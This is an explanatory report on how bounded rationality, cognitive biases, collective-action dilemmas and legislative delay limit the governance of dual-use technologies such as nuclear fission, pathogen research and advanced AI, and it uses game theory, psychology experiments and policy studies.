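# Do bounded rationality and collective-action failures limit the governance of dual-use technologies?

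## The claim and the basic concepts

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Nuclear fission can be used to generate electricity or to build bombs. Research on pathogens leads to vaccines, but it could also lead to a pathogen worse than the one under study. Advanced AI is a newer example. Export-control law uses the term more narrowly, for goods with both a civilian and a military use. Governance means the laws, treaties, standards, norms and company rules that steer how people develop and use such a technology. Many writers doubt that governance can cope with the most dangerous cases, because people and institutions decide with limited time, information and foresight, and because actors who would all gain from restraint often each have a reason not to exercise it.

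The early history of nuclear weapons shows both problems. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, who had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts what followed. Szilard tried to persuade fellow physicists not to publish on chain reactions, but this restraint did not last. Later he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, and the US government set out to build the bomb as fast as possible. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Germany would build a bomb first, but they continued after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union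 tested its own bomb in 1949, and at the peak of the Cold War the world held about 70,000 warheads.

Still, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have any, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. The definition of "limit" determines whether this counts as failed governance or as governance that came late and then worked tolerably well.

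### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that bounded rationality and collective-action failures make adequate governance of some dangerous technologies practically impossible. The weak claim is that they delay and distort governance and make it more expensive, but adequate governance remains possible. The nuclear record fits the weak claim well. It provides little evidence against the strong claim, because fission turned out to be relatively easy to govern. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make.

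Bostrom asks what would have happened without that piece of luck, if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. His more general "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts: states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, no reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, and a few of the world's many actors would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

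This comes close to the strong claim. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also denies that it implies doom, since much stronger policing and global governance could in principle stabilise such a world. The strong claim therefore also requires that these measures be unachievable in practice.

A few cases of adequate governance, kept up for decades, would largely refute the strong claim if the technologies had the features that are supposed to make the task hopeless: cheap to build, easy to hide, open to many actors, and rewarding for whoever breaks the rules. Success with just one technology would not refute the claim, which concerns only some technologies, and failure would not prove it, since governments fail at many things they could have done. The weak claim is harder to refute. Evidence against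 it would be that rules come as early and cost as little where interests clash and harms are hard to foresee as where neither is true. The claim would also be weaker if the delays had other causes, such as honest disagreement about values, or scientific uncertainty so deep that a perfect reasoner in sole charge would have waited too.

Counting disasters is not enough to judge whether governance is "adequate". In this report, governance succeeds when it averts the harm without sacrificing too much liberty or too many of the technology's benefits, so over-restriction is also a failure. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, the authorities close physics departments, ban the making of glass, seize batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot, and he describes this as the optimistic version. Even if such a regime prevented every further explosion, few people would call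 it a success. Milder cases are harder to judge because when a ban stops research that would have produced a vaccine, people die, but nobody can identify which deaths the ban caused. In his reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warns of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

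There is no formula for deciding how much harm is tolerable. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He chose this threshold by asking whether the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic measures needed to prevent it. The strong claim therefore depends partly on values, because someone who minds surveillance less will find fewer technologies ungovernable.

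### Bounded rationality

Economists long worked with an idealised decision-maker who knows all the relevant options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon pointed out that such a person must attach a value to every possible outcome, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. They must also be able to rank any outcome against any other, and know what each option will lead to, or at least the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Simon saw no evidence that people do or can perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed studying a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power people actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* traces that term to a work he published in 1957.

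Simon's main example is a man selling a house who decides that $15,000 is acceptable. He has to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next, so he takes the first one that reaches his figure. He lowers the figure if offers disappoint him and raises it if good ones come easily. Within a year Simon was using the verb "satisfice" for this, meaning to look for an option that is good enough and stop on finding it. Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon roughly estimated that eight further moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. In the two positions Simon tried, a player who looks only for clearly won positions, and checks the opponent's replies to promising moves, could get by with examining fewer than 100 variations.

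The seller and the chess player are boundedly rational, not irrational. Irrational people act against their own aims or ignore what they know. Boundedly rational people pursue their aims sensibly with the means they have, but can still go badly wrong because their simplified picture leaves something out. Sometimes simplifying is plainly better. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi. The full theory of rational choice requires them to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Rutherford's mistake also came from bounded rationality. In 1933 nobody had yet identified the fission of uranium, so he lacked the fact that would have changed his mind. Telling such people to be more rational is useless, but better information, more time or a simpler choice might help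 them.

Two details of Simon's 1955 paper bear on dangerous technologies. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, and they had no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose among the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones. Simon rightly called this crude empiricism, but a legislature facing a powerful new technology is in much the same position as the people he tested. He also noted that a person who finds nothing satisfactory can search more widely or settle for less. A treaty conference has the same two options, and if it settles for less, it may still sincerely report success.

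### Collective action

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless their group is quite small or something, such as coercion or a separate reward for those who contribute, gets them to act. The argument holds even when everyone in the group agrees about the common good and how to reach it.

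Suppose that a thousand laboratories would all suffer if any one of them leaked a pathogen, and that each can spend 10 on containment. One laboratory's spending reduces the expected damage to the whole group by 100, or 0.1 per laboratory. If every laboratory spent the money, each would pay 10 and get back 100. But no single laboratory gains by spending, because its own 10 returns only 0.1 to it, and it benefits from the others' containment either way. A laboratory that enjoys this shared benefit while leaving the cost to others is free riding.

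Now suppose there are five laboratories. Each one's share of the 100 is 20, so a laboratory gains by spending 10 even if no other does. But suppose spending a second 10 would reduce the damage by only a further 40. The group would gain from it, but the laboratory that paid would recover only 8, so it stops after the first 10. Olson described small groups as behaving this way, taking some voluntary action but usually stopping before they reach the best level for the group. He also found that the largest members tend to carry a disproportionate share of the burden. For technologies held by a few states or companies, the theory therefore predicts too little restraint rather than none.

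The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The label fits large groups of strictly self-interested people. Olson allowed that altruistic or irrational members might sometimes serve the common interest, but thought this usually had no practical importance. How far he was right is an empirical question.

### Two payoff tables

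The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that Olson's argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Two players are enough to show how it works. Suppose A and B are developing a dangerous technology. Each can race, developing it as fast as possible, or pace, developing it only as fast as safety measures advance. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

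| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both pacing. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone.

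The order of the payoffs matters more than their size. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for defecting alone is highest, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. If the middle two are swapped, the dilemma disappears because the players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Game theorists call that game Deadlock, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains an example. A single round of its simulated race gives each player 2 for mutual unsafe development and 1 for mutual safety. Mutual safety has a higher total payoff only when the risk of losing everything over the whole race can exceed about 13 per cent. Racers can therefore prefer a race that harms mainly other people.

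Suppose a lone racer also suffers from the disaster that racing makes likely, so its payoff in the table falls from 4 to 2. The other payoffs stay the same, assuming they already include the damage.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A now does best by pacing, which gives it 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still does best by racing, which gives it 1 instead of 0. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual pacing. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each is tempted to catch a hare alone. Pacing is the better choice for A only if A thinks B is more likely than not to pace.

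Some writers on AI think a similar change applies to rival states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) or pause. In their model, losing control of it harms both states. As that harm grows relative to the prize for winning, the situation can change from one where racing is the only stable outcome to one where a mutual pause is stable too, provided the states trust each other. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the states face a trust problem, but for a different reason. They argue that the case for racing assumes a system strong enough to overcome a superpower's armed forces, and that losing control of such a system would threaten the state that built it. Both arguments depend on the size of the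 shared loss, which nobody has measured, and on whether governments believe in it, which can change.

The two games call for different remedies. Trust doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because A races and gets 4 even when certain that B will pace. The payoffs have to change. Any penalty above 1 on whoever races would make pacing the better choice whatever the other side does. With a penalty of 2, for example, racing would bring 2 against a pacer and −1 against a racer. But somebody must be able to detect racing and impose the penalty, which is hard between sovereign states.

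In the stag hunt, A and B don't need the threat of a penalty to pace, only good reason to believe that the other will pace too. Promises alone are weak evidence, because even if B intends to race, it gets 2 instead of 1 when A paces, and so has a motive to promise restraint falsely. This is why there is interest in verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. Verification is also useful in the prisoner's dilemma, but there it has to lead to a penalty.

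*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (De Neufville and Baum, 2021), a primer that applies this social science to AI, defines collective action broadly, as actions by two or more agents that combine to achieve a result. Its main distinction, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, is between situations where individual and collective interests diverge, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and situations where they converge, as when firms need a common technical platform. Cooperation is generally easier where they converge. The stag hunt falls between the two, since the players agree on the best outcome but may still miss it out of caution. De Neufville and Baum review government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by communities as solutions, and expect no single one to solve every problem.

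### How the two failures differ

The prisoner's dilemma would disappear if everyone had the same aims. If A and B both cared only about their combined payoff, they would both pace, because that payoff is 6 when both pace, 4 when one races and 2 when both race. Bounded rationality would remain, since people who shared a single purpose could still have believed Rutherford when he dismissed atomic power in 1933.

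If everyone reasoned perfectly, nobody would overlook a consequence or misjudge a probability. The prisoner's dilemma would remain, because the players who ended up with 1 each made no mistake.

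## How people judge rare, very large and fast-growing risks

Simon described how people simplify a problem until they can handle it. In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to study the mistakes this causes. People often answer a hard question about probability with a rule of thumb, or heuristic, which usually gives a good enough answer but under some conditions produces errors in the same direction every time. Psychologists call such a repeated error a bias. When many voters or legislators judge the same risk, their random errors largely cancel out, but a shared bias remains.

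### Dangers nobody remembers

One of these heuristics is availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether English words of three or more letters more often begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most people chose the first letter, because it is easier to recall words by how they begin, but R is more common as the third letter. Nobody can recall an example of a disaster that has never happened, so it tends to seem less likely than it is.

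Many people on flood plains refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates suggested that they treat the floods they have recently experienced as the worst that can happen. Dams can add to the problem by stopping small floods, because people then take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through does so much damage that average yearly losses rise. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from this research that people may well underestimate the risk of human extinction, because humanity has never experienced it. The argument is plausible, but it only suggests the direction of the error and not its size, since psychologists can compare beliefs about floods with flood records but have no such record for extinction.

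In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that near-misses often make people less cautious, although in principle they could make up for the lack of real disasters. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a spacecraft project that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager more like the successful one than the one who failed, though all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover on through a dust storm. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed took the risk more often than those who didn't, although both groups had the same information about the chance of damage.

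People easily give too much weight to having survived a danger when losses are rare and large, although survival is some evidence of safety when nobody knows the odds. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with 98 per cent probability and loses $1,000 with 2 per cent. It loses an average of $10.20 a round, yet about half of those who hold it for 34 rounds never lose money. Space shuttles had returned safely with damaged rubber seals before 1986, when a seal stiffened in the cold and caused the loss of *Challenger*. But Yudkowsky notes that to prevent the disaster, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious at the time, which would have cost far more than the single repair that seems obvious afterwards.

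People also misjudge disasters that have many possible causes. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose between two bets. One was on drawing at least one red marble in seven attempts from a bag in which 10 per cent were red, and the other was on drawing red all seven times from a bag in which 90 per cent were red. Participants consistently preferred the second bet, which wins 48 per cent of the time, to the first, which wins 52 per cent. People thus tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen, and to overestimate the chance that every step of a plan will work. Roy-Stang and Davies argue that people will therefore tend to underestimate the total risk of losing control of advanced AI systems if this could happen in many separate ways, each of them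 improbable.

### Large numbers and fast growth

When people say how much they would pay to prevent a harm, their answers can depend very little on its size. Psychologists call this scope neglect. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (2010, first issued in 1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets over oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers, as Yudkowsky reports them, were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and put a price on the feeling this gives them, which hardly depends on the number of birds.

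The bird study has weaknesses. Respondents also read that the deaths amounted to much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent or about 2 per cent of the bird population, so they may have reacted to percentages that all sound small. Exxon, which held the 1992 copyright, had reason to welcome the result, because Alaska had used a survey of this kind to value the harm from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Limited household budgets can explain, without any bias, why nobody offered $8,000 to save the 200,000 birds, but they don't explain why the answers hardly rose at all.

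Studies have found a milder version of the same error when people value preventing human deaths. Carson and Mitchell (1995), whose figures Yudkowsky cites, raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The amount people said they would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Yudkowsky infers that when a possible disaster grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million, people do not become ten times as determined to prevent it. He also thinks that death tolls well above those of the worst disasters in history trigger a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that humanity may not deserve to survive. Surveys would be needed to establish how common that attitude is.

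Some harms start small and multiply. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to estimate by intuition its value five years later. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so it would pass 20,000. Adding the last year's rise of 93 five more times would give only 613. In tasks of this kind, Wagenaar and Sagaria often found that two-thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct figure. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growing quantities improved the estimates.

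For governance, fast growth is mainly a problem of timing. A harm that doubles every month is still at an eighth of the tolerable level three months before reaching it. A legislature that needs a year to act would have to start when the harm was less than 1/4,000 of that level.

Real growth eventually slows, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants only had to continue a series, whereas a government must also guess when the growth will stop. Roy-Stang and Davies warn of the opposite mistake with AI, extending a short burst of progress into the future and overlooking signs of a plateau.

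### Risks that people exaggerate

People overestimate risks that make news and underestimate those that don't, because they judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind (availability). In research that Yudkowsky summarises, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found that people greatly overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents kill as many people as disease, when disease kills about 16 times as many. Combs and Slovic (1979) then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely followed the papers' selective coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

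A vivid description can make a risk seem even greater. In a 1993 study that Yudkowsky also cites, business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. One group would pay an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home alone, another $13.90 for the flights there and back, and a third $7.44 for the whole trip, even though that includes both flights. Strong feelings can also make people almost ignore probability, an error the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) found that people would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance.

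People particularly dread events that kill many at once, and trying to avoid them can be dangerous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this switch caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year.

People also seem to judge a technology's benefits and risks by a general good or bad feeling about it. Finucane and colleagues (2000) gave people information about either the benefits or the risks of technologies such as nuclear power. Those who came to think the benefits were larger also came to think the risks were smaller, though they had learned nothing about the risks. Time pressure made the effect much stronger. This bias matters especially for dual-use technology because more powerful technologies often bring both larger benefits and larger risks. Yudkowsky admits that he made this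 mistake when he first thought about AI. He expected more benefit from it than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it.

The biases alone therefore don't predict whether people will worry too much or too little about AI. Roy-Stang and Davies point out that films about killer robots and repeated headlines about extinction could inflate the perceived risk, while companies' repeated assurances that their products are safe could reduce it. They reviewed existing research and ran no experiment, so how strongly these effects shape opinions about AI is an open question.

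### Politicians and experts

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, not people who negotiate treaties or license laboratories. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave similar tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They concluded that politicians are at least as prone to common decision-making errors as other citizens, and in some respects more prone. The detailed results in the *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* support the first claim better than the second.

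One task concerned a disease that threatens several hundred people. Participants chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same result on average. Some saw the results described as lives saved, and others saw equivalent numbers described as deaths. Of about 150 politicians, 41 per cent chose the gamble in the version about lives saved and 80 per cent in the version about deaths. Among citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 per cent. The wording shifted the politicians' choices about as much as the citizens'.

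In another task, 84 per cent of 382 politicians and 71 per cent of 4,415 citizens voted to spend a further $100 million on a government loan programme that had returned less than planned. Sheffer and colleagues see this as a tendency to keep spending because of past losses. But participants also read that officials expected to recover both the new money and the whole shortfall, so they may have voted for the extension because they trusted the officials. If past losses had driven the votes, support should have risen with the size of the loss. Among politicians, it was 86 per cent after a shortfall of $50 million and 81 per cent after one of $200 million, a difference that could be due to chance.

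The evidence that politicians favour existing policy more than citizens do is also weak. Politicians chose whichever economic plan the researchers presented as the current one 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for citizens, and the margins of error overlap.

A wider comparison also suggests that elites and citizens react in similar ways. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run in parallel on both groups. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, and that this result held up in many further tests. Elite samples tend to be small, however, so some real differences may have gone unnoticed.

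Office-holders can also misjudge the people they represent. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024 and found that foreign-policy elites overestimated how isolationist the American public was. A government that makes this mistake may also overestimate domestic opposition to an international agreement.

Technical experts know more of the relevant facts, but they are often too sure of their estimates. In a 1976 study that Yudkowsky describes, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each also gave a range that they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics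 over roughly twenty years. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that the experts did worse on average than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with a single idea.

AI progress has also been hard to forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier ones. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. By 2026 AI progress had also outpaced a forecast the institute had collected for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems.

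Both misses are consistent with people underestimating fast growth, though two cases are too few to establish it. They also concern what AI can do, and a forecaster who gets that wrong could still be right about how dangerous AI is.

### Simple rules, training and pooled forecasts

Gigerenzer thinks this research gives too gloomy a picture of human judgement. Psychologists who catalogue errors mostly use problems with a known right answer, such as bets with stated odds. Outside the laboratory, as Simon argued, people often cannot calculate the best choice. Gigerenzer prefers to judge a rule of thumb by whether it works in the conditions where people use it, and he calls one that works "ecologically rational".

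Some errors also shrink when people get the same information in a clearer form. Suppose a laboratory has a leak on 1 per cent of days. Its alarm sounds on 80 per cent of the days with a leak and on 10 per cent of the days without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a leak is only about 7 per cent, but people given these percentages may think it is about 80 per cent. The correct answer is easier to see in numbers of days. In 1,000 days, the alarm sounds on 8 of the 10 days with a leak and on 99 of the 990 days without one, so only 8 of the 107 alarms are real.

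Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can be more accurate than complicated ones. One of them, "take the best", compares two options on the most reliable clue and looks at the next clue only if there is a tie. If the first clue outweighs all the others together, ignoring them doesn't change the answer. When data are scarce, a complicated model can fit accidents in past data that will not recur, and its predictions then vary a great deal from one sample to the next. A simple rule's predictions may be somewhat wrong on average but vary much less, so that its total error is smaller. Gigerenzer and other researchers have found many such cases in computer simulations.

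The collapse of a hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, supports Gigerenzer's case for simple rules. According to Yudkowsky, the fund's model gave a negligible probability to the market conditions of 1998, and the fund had $125 billion in leverage on $4.72 billion of its own capital. A crude limit on borrowing would have reduced the losses without requiring anyone to predict those conditions. But people on a flood plain also follow a simple rule when they prepare only for the worst flood they have seen. That rule works where losses vary little and experience is plentiful, and new technologies rarely meet either condition. Gigerenzer's case therefore gives good reason to set simple safety limits, but it does not show that the rules people already use suit new dangers.

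Training can improve judgement. Yudkowsky describes a study in which Alpert and Raiffa asked people factual questions and had them give ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answers. Before training, 34 per cent of the answers were outside the ranges. After feedback and an explanation of overconfidence, 19 per cent were, still far above the 2 per cent that accurate confidence would produce. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011, Tetlock and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training in probability. Over four years, the training improved their accuracy scores by 6 to 11 per cent.

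Talking to other people also reduces errors in judgement. Tversky and Kahneman found that most people think a woman described as a campaigner for social justice is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Roy-Stang and Davies report a later version in which 58 per cent of people made this mistake. Small rewards for a correct answer reduced this to 33 per cent, and letting people consult two others reduced it to 17 per cent.

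Averaging forecasts can remove some of the remaining error. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance, another gives it 60 per cent, and the event happens. Tournaments commonly score a forecast by squaring its distance from the outcome, so lower scores are better. The two forecasters score 0.64 and 0.16, which averages 0.40, but their average forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.36. The improvement comes entirely from their disagreement. If both had said 2 per cent, averaging would have gained nothing, and for the same reason it couldn't have corrected the superforecasters' mistake about the mathematics olympiad.

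AI systems could make good forecasts cheaper and more widely available. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model in its ForecastBench test scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026 if the trend continued. Because these models learn from human writing, they may share some common human errors.

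Forecasters, whether human or machine, are much harder to test on rare catastrophes than on elections or wars. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and a forecaster says 0.1 per cent. The forecast is too low by a factor of ten, but the error adds an average of only 0.000081 to the forecaster's Brier score, so it would take a very long record to tell this forecaster from a good one. Success in forecasting elections or wars is useful evidence of general skill, but weak evidence that a forecaster can judge the risk of a rare catastrophe.

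### From the laboratory to policy

Researchers can show in a laboratory that wording, vividness or recent experience changes people's choices by varying one factor and holding the rest constant, but such experiments cannot show that the same bias produced a particular law. For example, a government may spend little on preparing for pandemics because of availability bias, because it is leaving the cost to other countries, or because it has more urgent needs.

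Governments also have time, staff and opponents who look for mistakes, and the experiments on consultation suggest that these help. Overall, the evidence supports the weak claim, that bounded rationality delays and distorts governance. It supports the strong claim less, because the errors vary in direction and training or better procedures can reduce some of them.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), as Yudkowsky recounts, based an experiment on a real case in which a city had decided not to pay for a watchman at a drawbridge. Participants were to call the city negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was above 10 per cent. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76 per cent thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57 per cent called the city negligent. In a third group, who were told of the flood but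 warned not to let it influence their judgement, 56 per cent still did. An official who proposes an expensive precaution against a rare disaster can therefore expect many people to call it unnecessary beforehand, even if they would blame the official for its absence afterwards.

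## How legislatures and agencies fall behind a technology

Before a government can enforce a rule against a new danger, somebody has to notice the danger, lawmakers have to make time for it, officials have to draft the rule, and an agency has to find people who can enforce it. If these steps take 6, 18, 30 and 12 months, the rule takes effect after five and a half years. Hiring more drafters might save a year, but it would not shorten the 18 months it takes lawmakers to get to the issue.

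Even noticing a danger is hard when the evidence is inside companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that outsiders, including policymakers, struggle to judge how fast AI is advancing because most of the research happens within the leading laboratories (quoted in NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or campaign groups. Many doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 spread around the world, a government adviser on epidemics predicted that the world would take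 pandemic preparation seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with terrorism after 11 September.

Several interviewees blamed a lack of time. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who can think only about the next thing. Another interviewee said that a health ministry asking the treasury for "preparedness" money must define the term and say what return the money will bring, but that budget officials have no standard definition. Limited attention sometimes helped those who wanted change. One interviewee persuaded a congressional aide to alter a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of catastrophic risk. The member of Congress the aide worked for did not much care about the subject.

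Nathan and Hyams distinguish topics that governments neglect by accident, because nobody has time for them, from topics they neglect because of elections or military and economic competition. Better procedures could fix the accidental neglect without political conflict. Their interviews with policymakers can't show how much of the problem is accidental, since they recruited participants through personal contacts and did not claim that the sample represented policymakers in general. The participants also named obstacles in institutions and world politics but no new ones in individual policymakers, perhaps partly because they were describing their own profession.

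### Attention as a bottleneck

Legislatures rarely lack information, because interest groups, think tanks and government agencies compete to supply it. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) follow Simon in treating attention as the scarce resource. They give the example of Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. US policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant until the news media published photographs of the abuse.

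Jones and Baumgartner test this idea on budgets. If a government weighed all incoming information each year and adjusted its spending to match, each adjustment would combine many independent influences. Such sums tend to follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which moderate changes are common and huge ones almost never happen. An older theory, incrementalism, predicts the same pattern because it treats each year's budget as last year's plus a small adjustment.

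Yearly changes in US federal spending from 1947 to 2003 did not fit that curve. Too many were tiny or enormous, and too few were moderate. The typical programme grew by about 4 per cent a year after inflation, but some increases were so extreme that they raised the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from about 35 to 343 percentage points.

Jones and Baumgartner attribute the pattern to the way attention shifts. If the need for a rule grows by one unit a year and lawmakers take up the subject only when the gap reaches ten units, they do nothing for nine years and then make a change ten times as large as a yearly adjustment. They respond too slowly at first and then have to make a large change quickly, often with little experience of the subject.

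Policy could change in bursts even if governments paid perfect attention, because wars and financial crises come in bursts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) addresses this objection by comparing several stages of policymaking within the United States, Belgium and Denmark. All the stages in a country face the same events, so differences between them must come from the institutions. In each country, changes were more abrupt at later stages, such as budgets, where decisions are harder to reach. The paper compares this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds.

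The budget pattern is well established. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports it in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary, and *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014) finds that the excess of very large changes holds up well in further tests. The cause of the pattern is less certain, because friction comes partly from limited attention and partly from the need to win over people with different interests, and budget totals don't show how much each contributes.

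### Acting early or acting late

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem that would trouble even an attentive legislature. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol shows how dependence on a technology builds up. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. Carmakers then designed engines around the fuel, and refiners built plants to produce it. The US government began to phase it out in the 1970s but did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Ignorance explains only part of the delay, because Alice Hamilton, a physician and expert on industrial poisons, warned of the danger in 1925. For decades afterwards, the lead industry paid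 for much of the research into its product's safety.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, for example, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Governments can also require testing that reveals harms earlier. Drug regulators require trials before a medicine goes on sale, so they learn about many harms while they can still refuse a licence. Trials are less likely to detect harms that are rare or appear only once millions of people use a product.

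### The EU AI Act as a timeline

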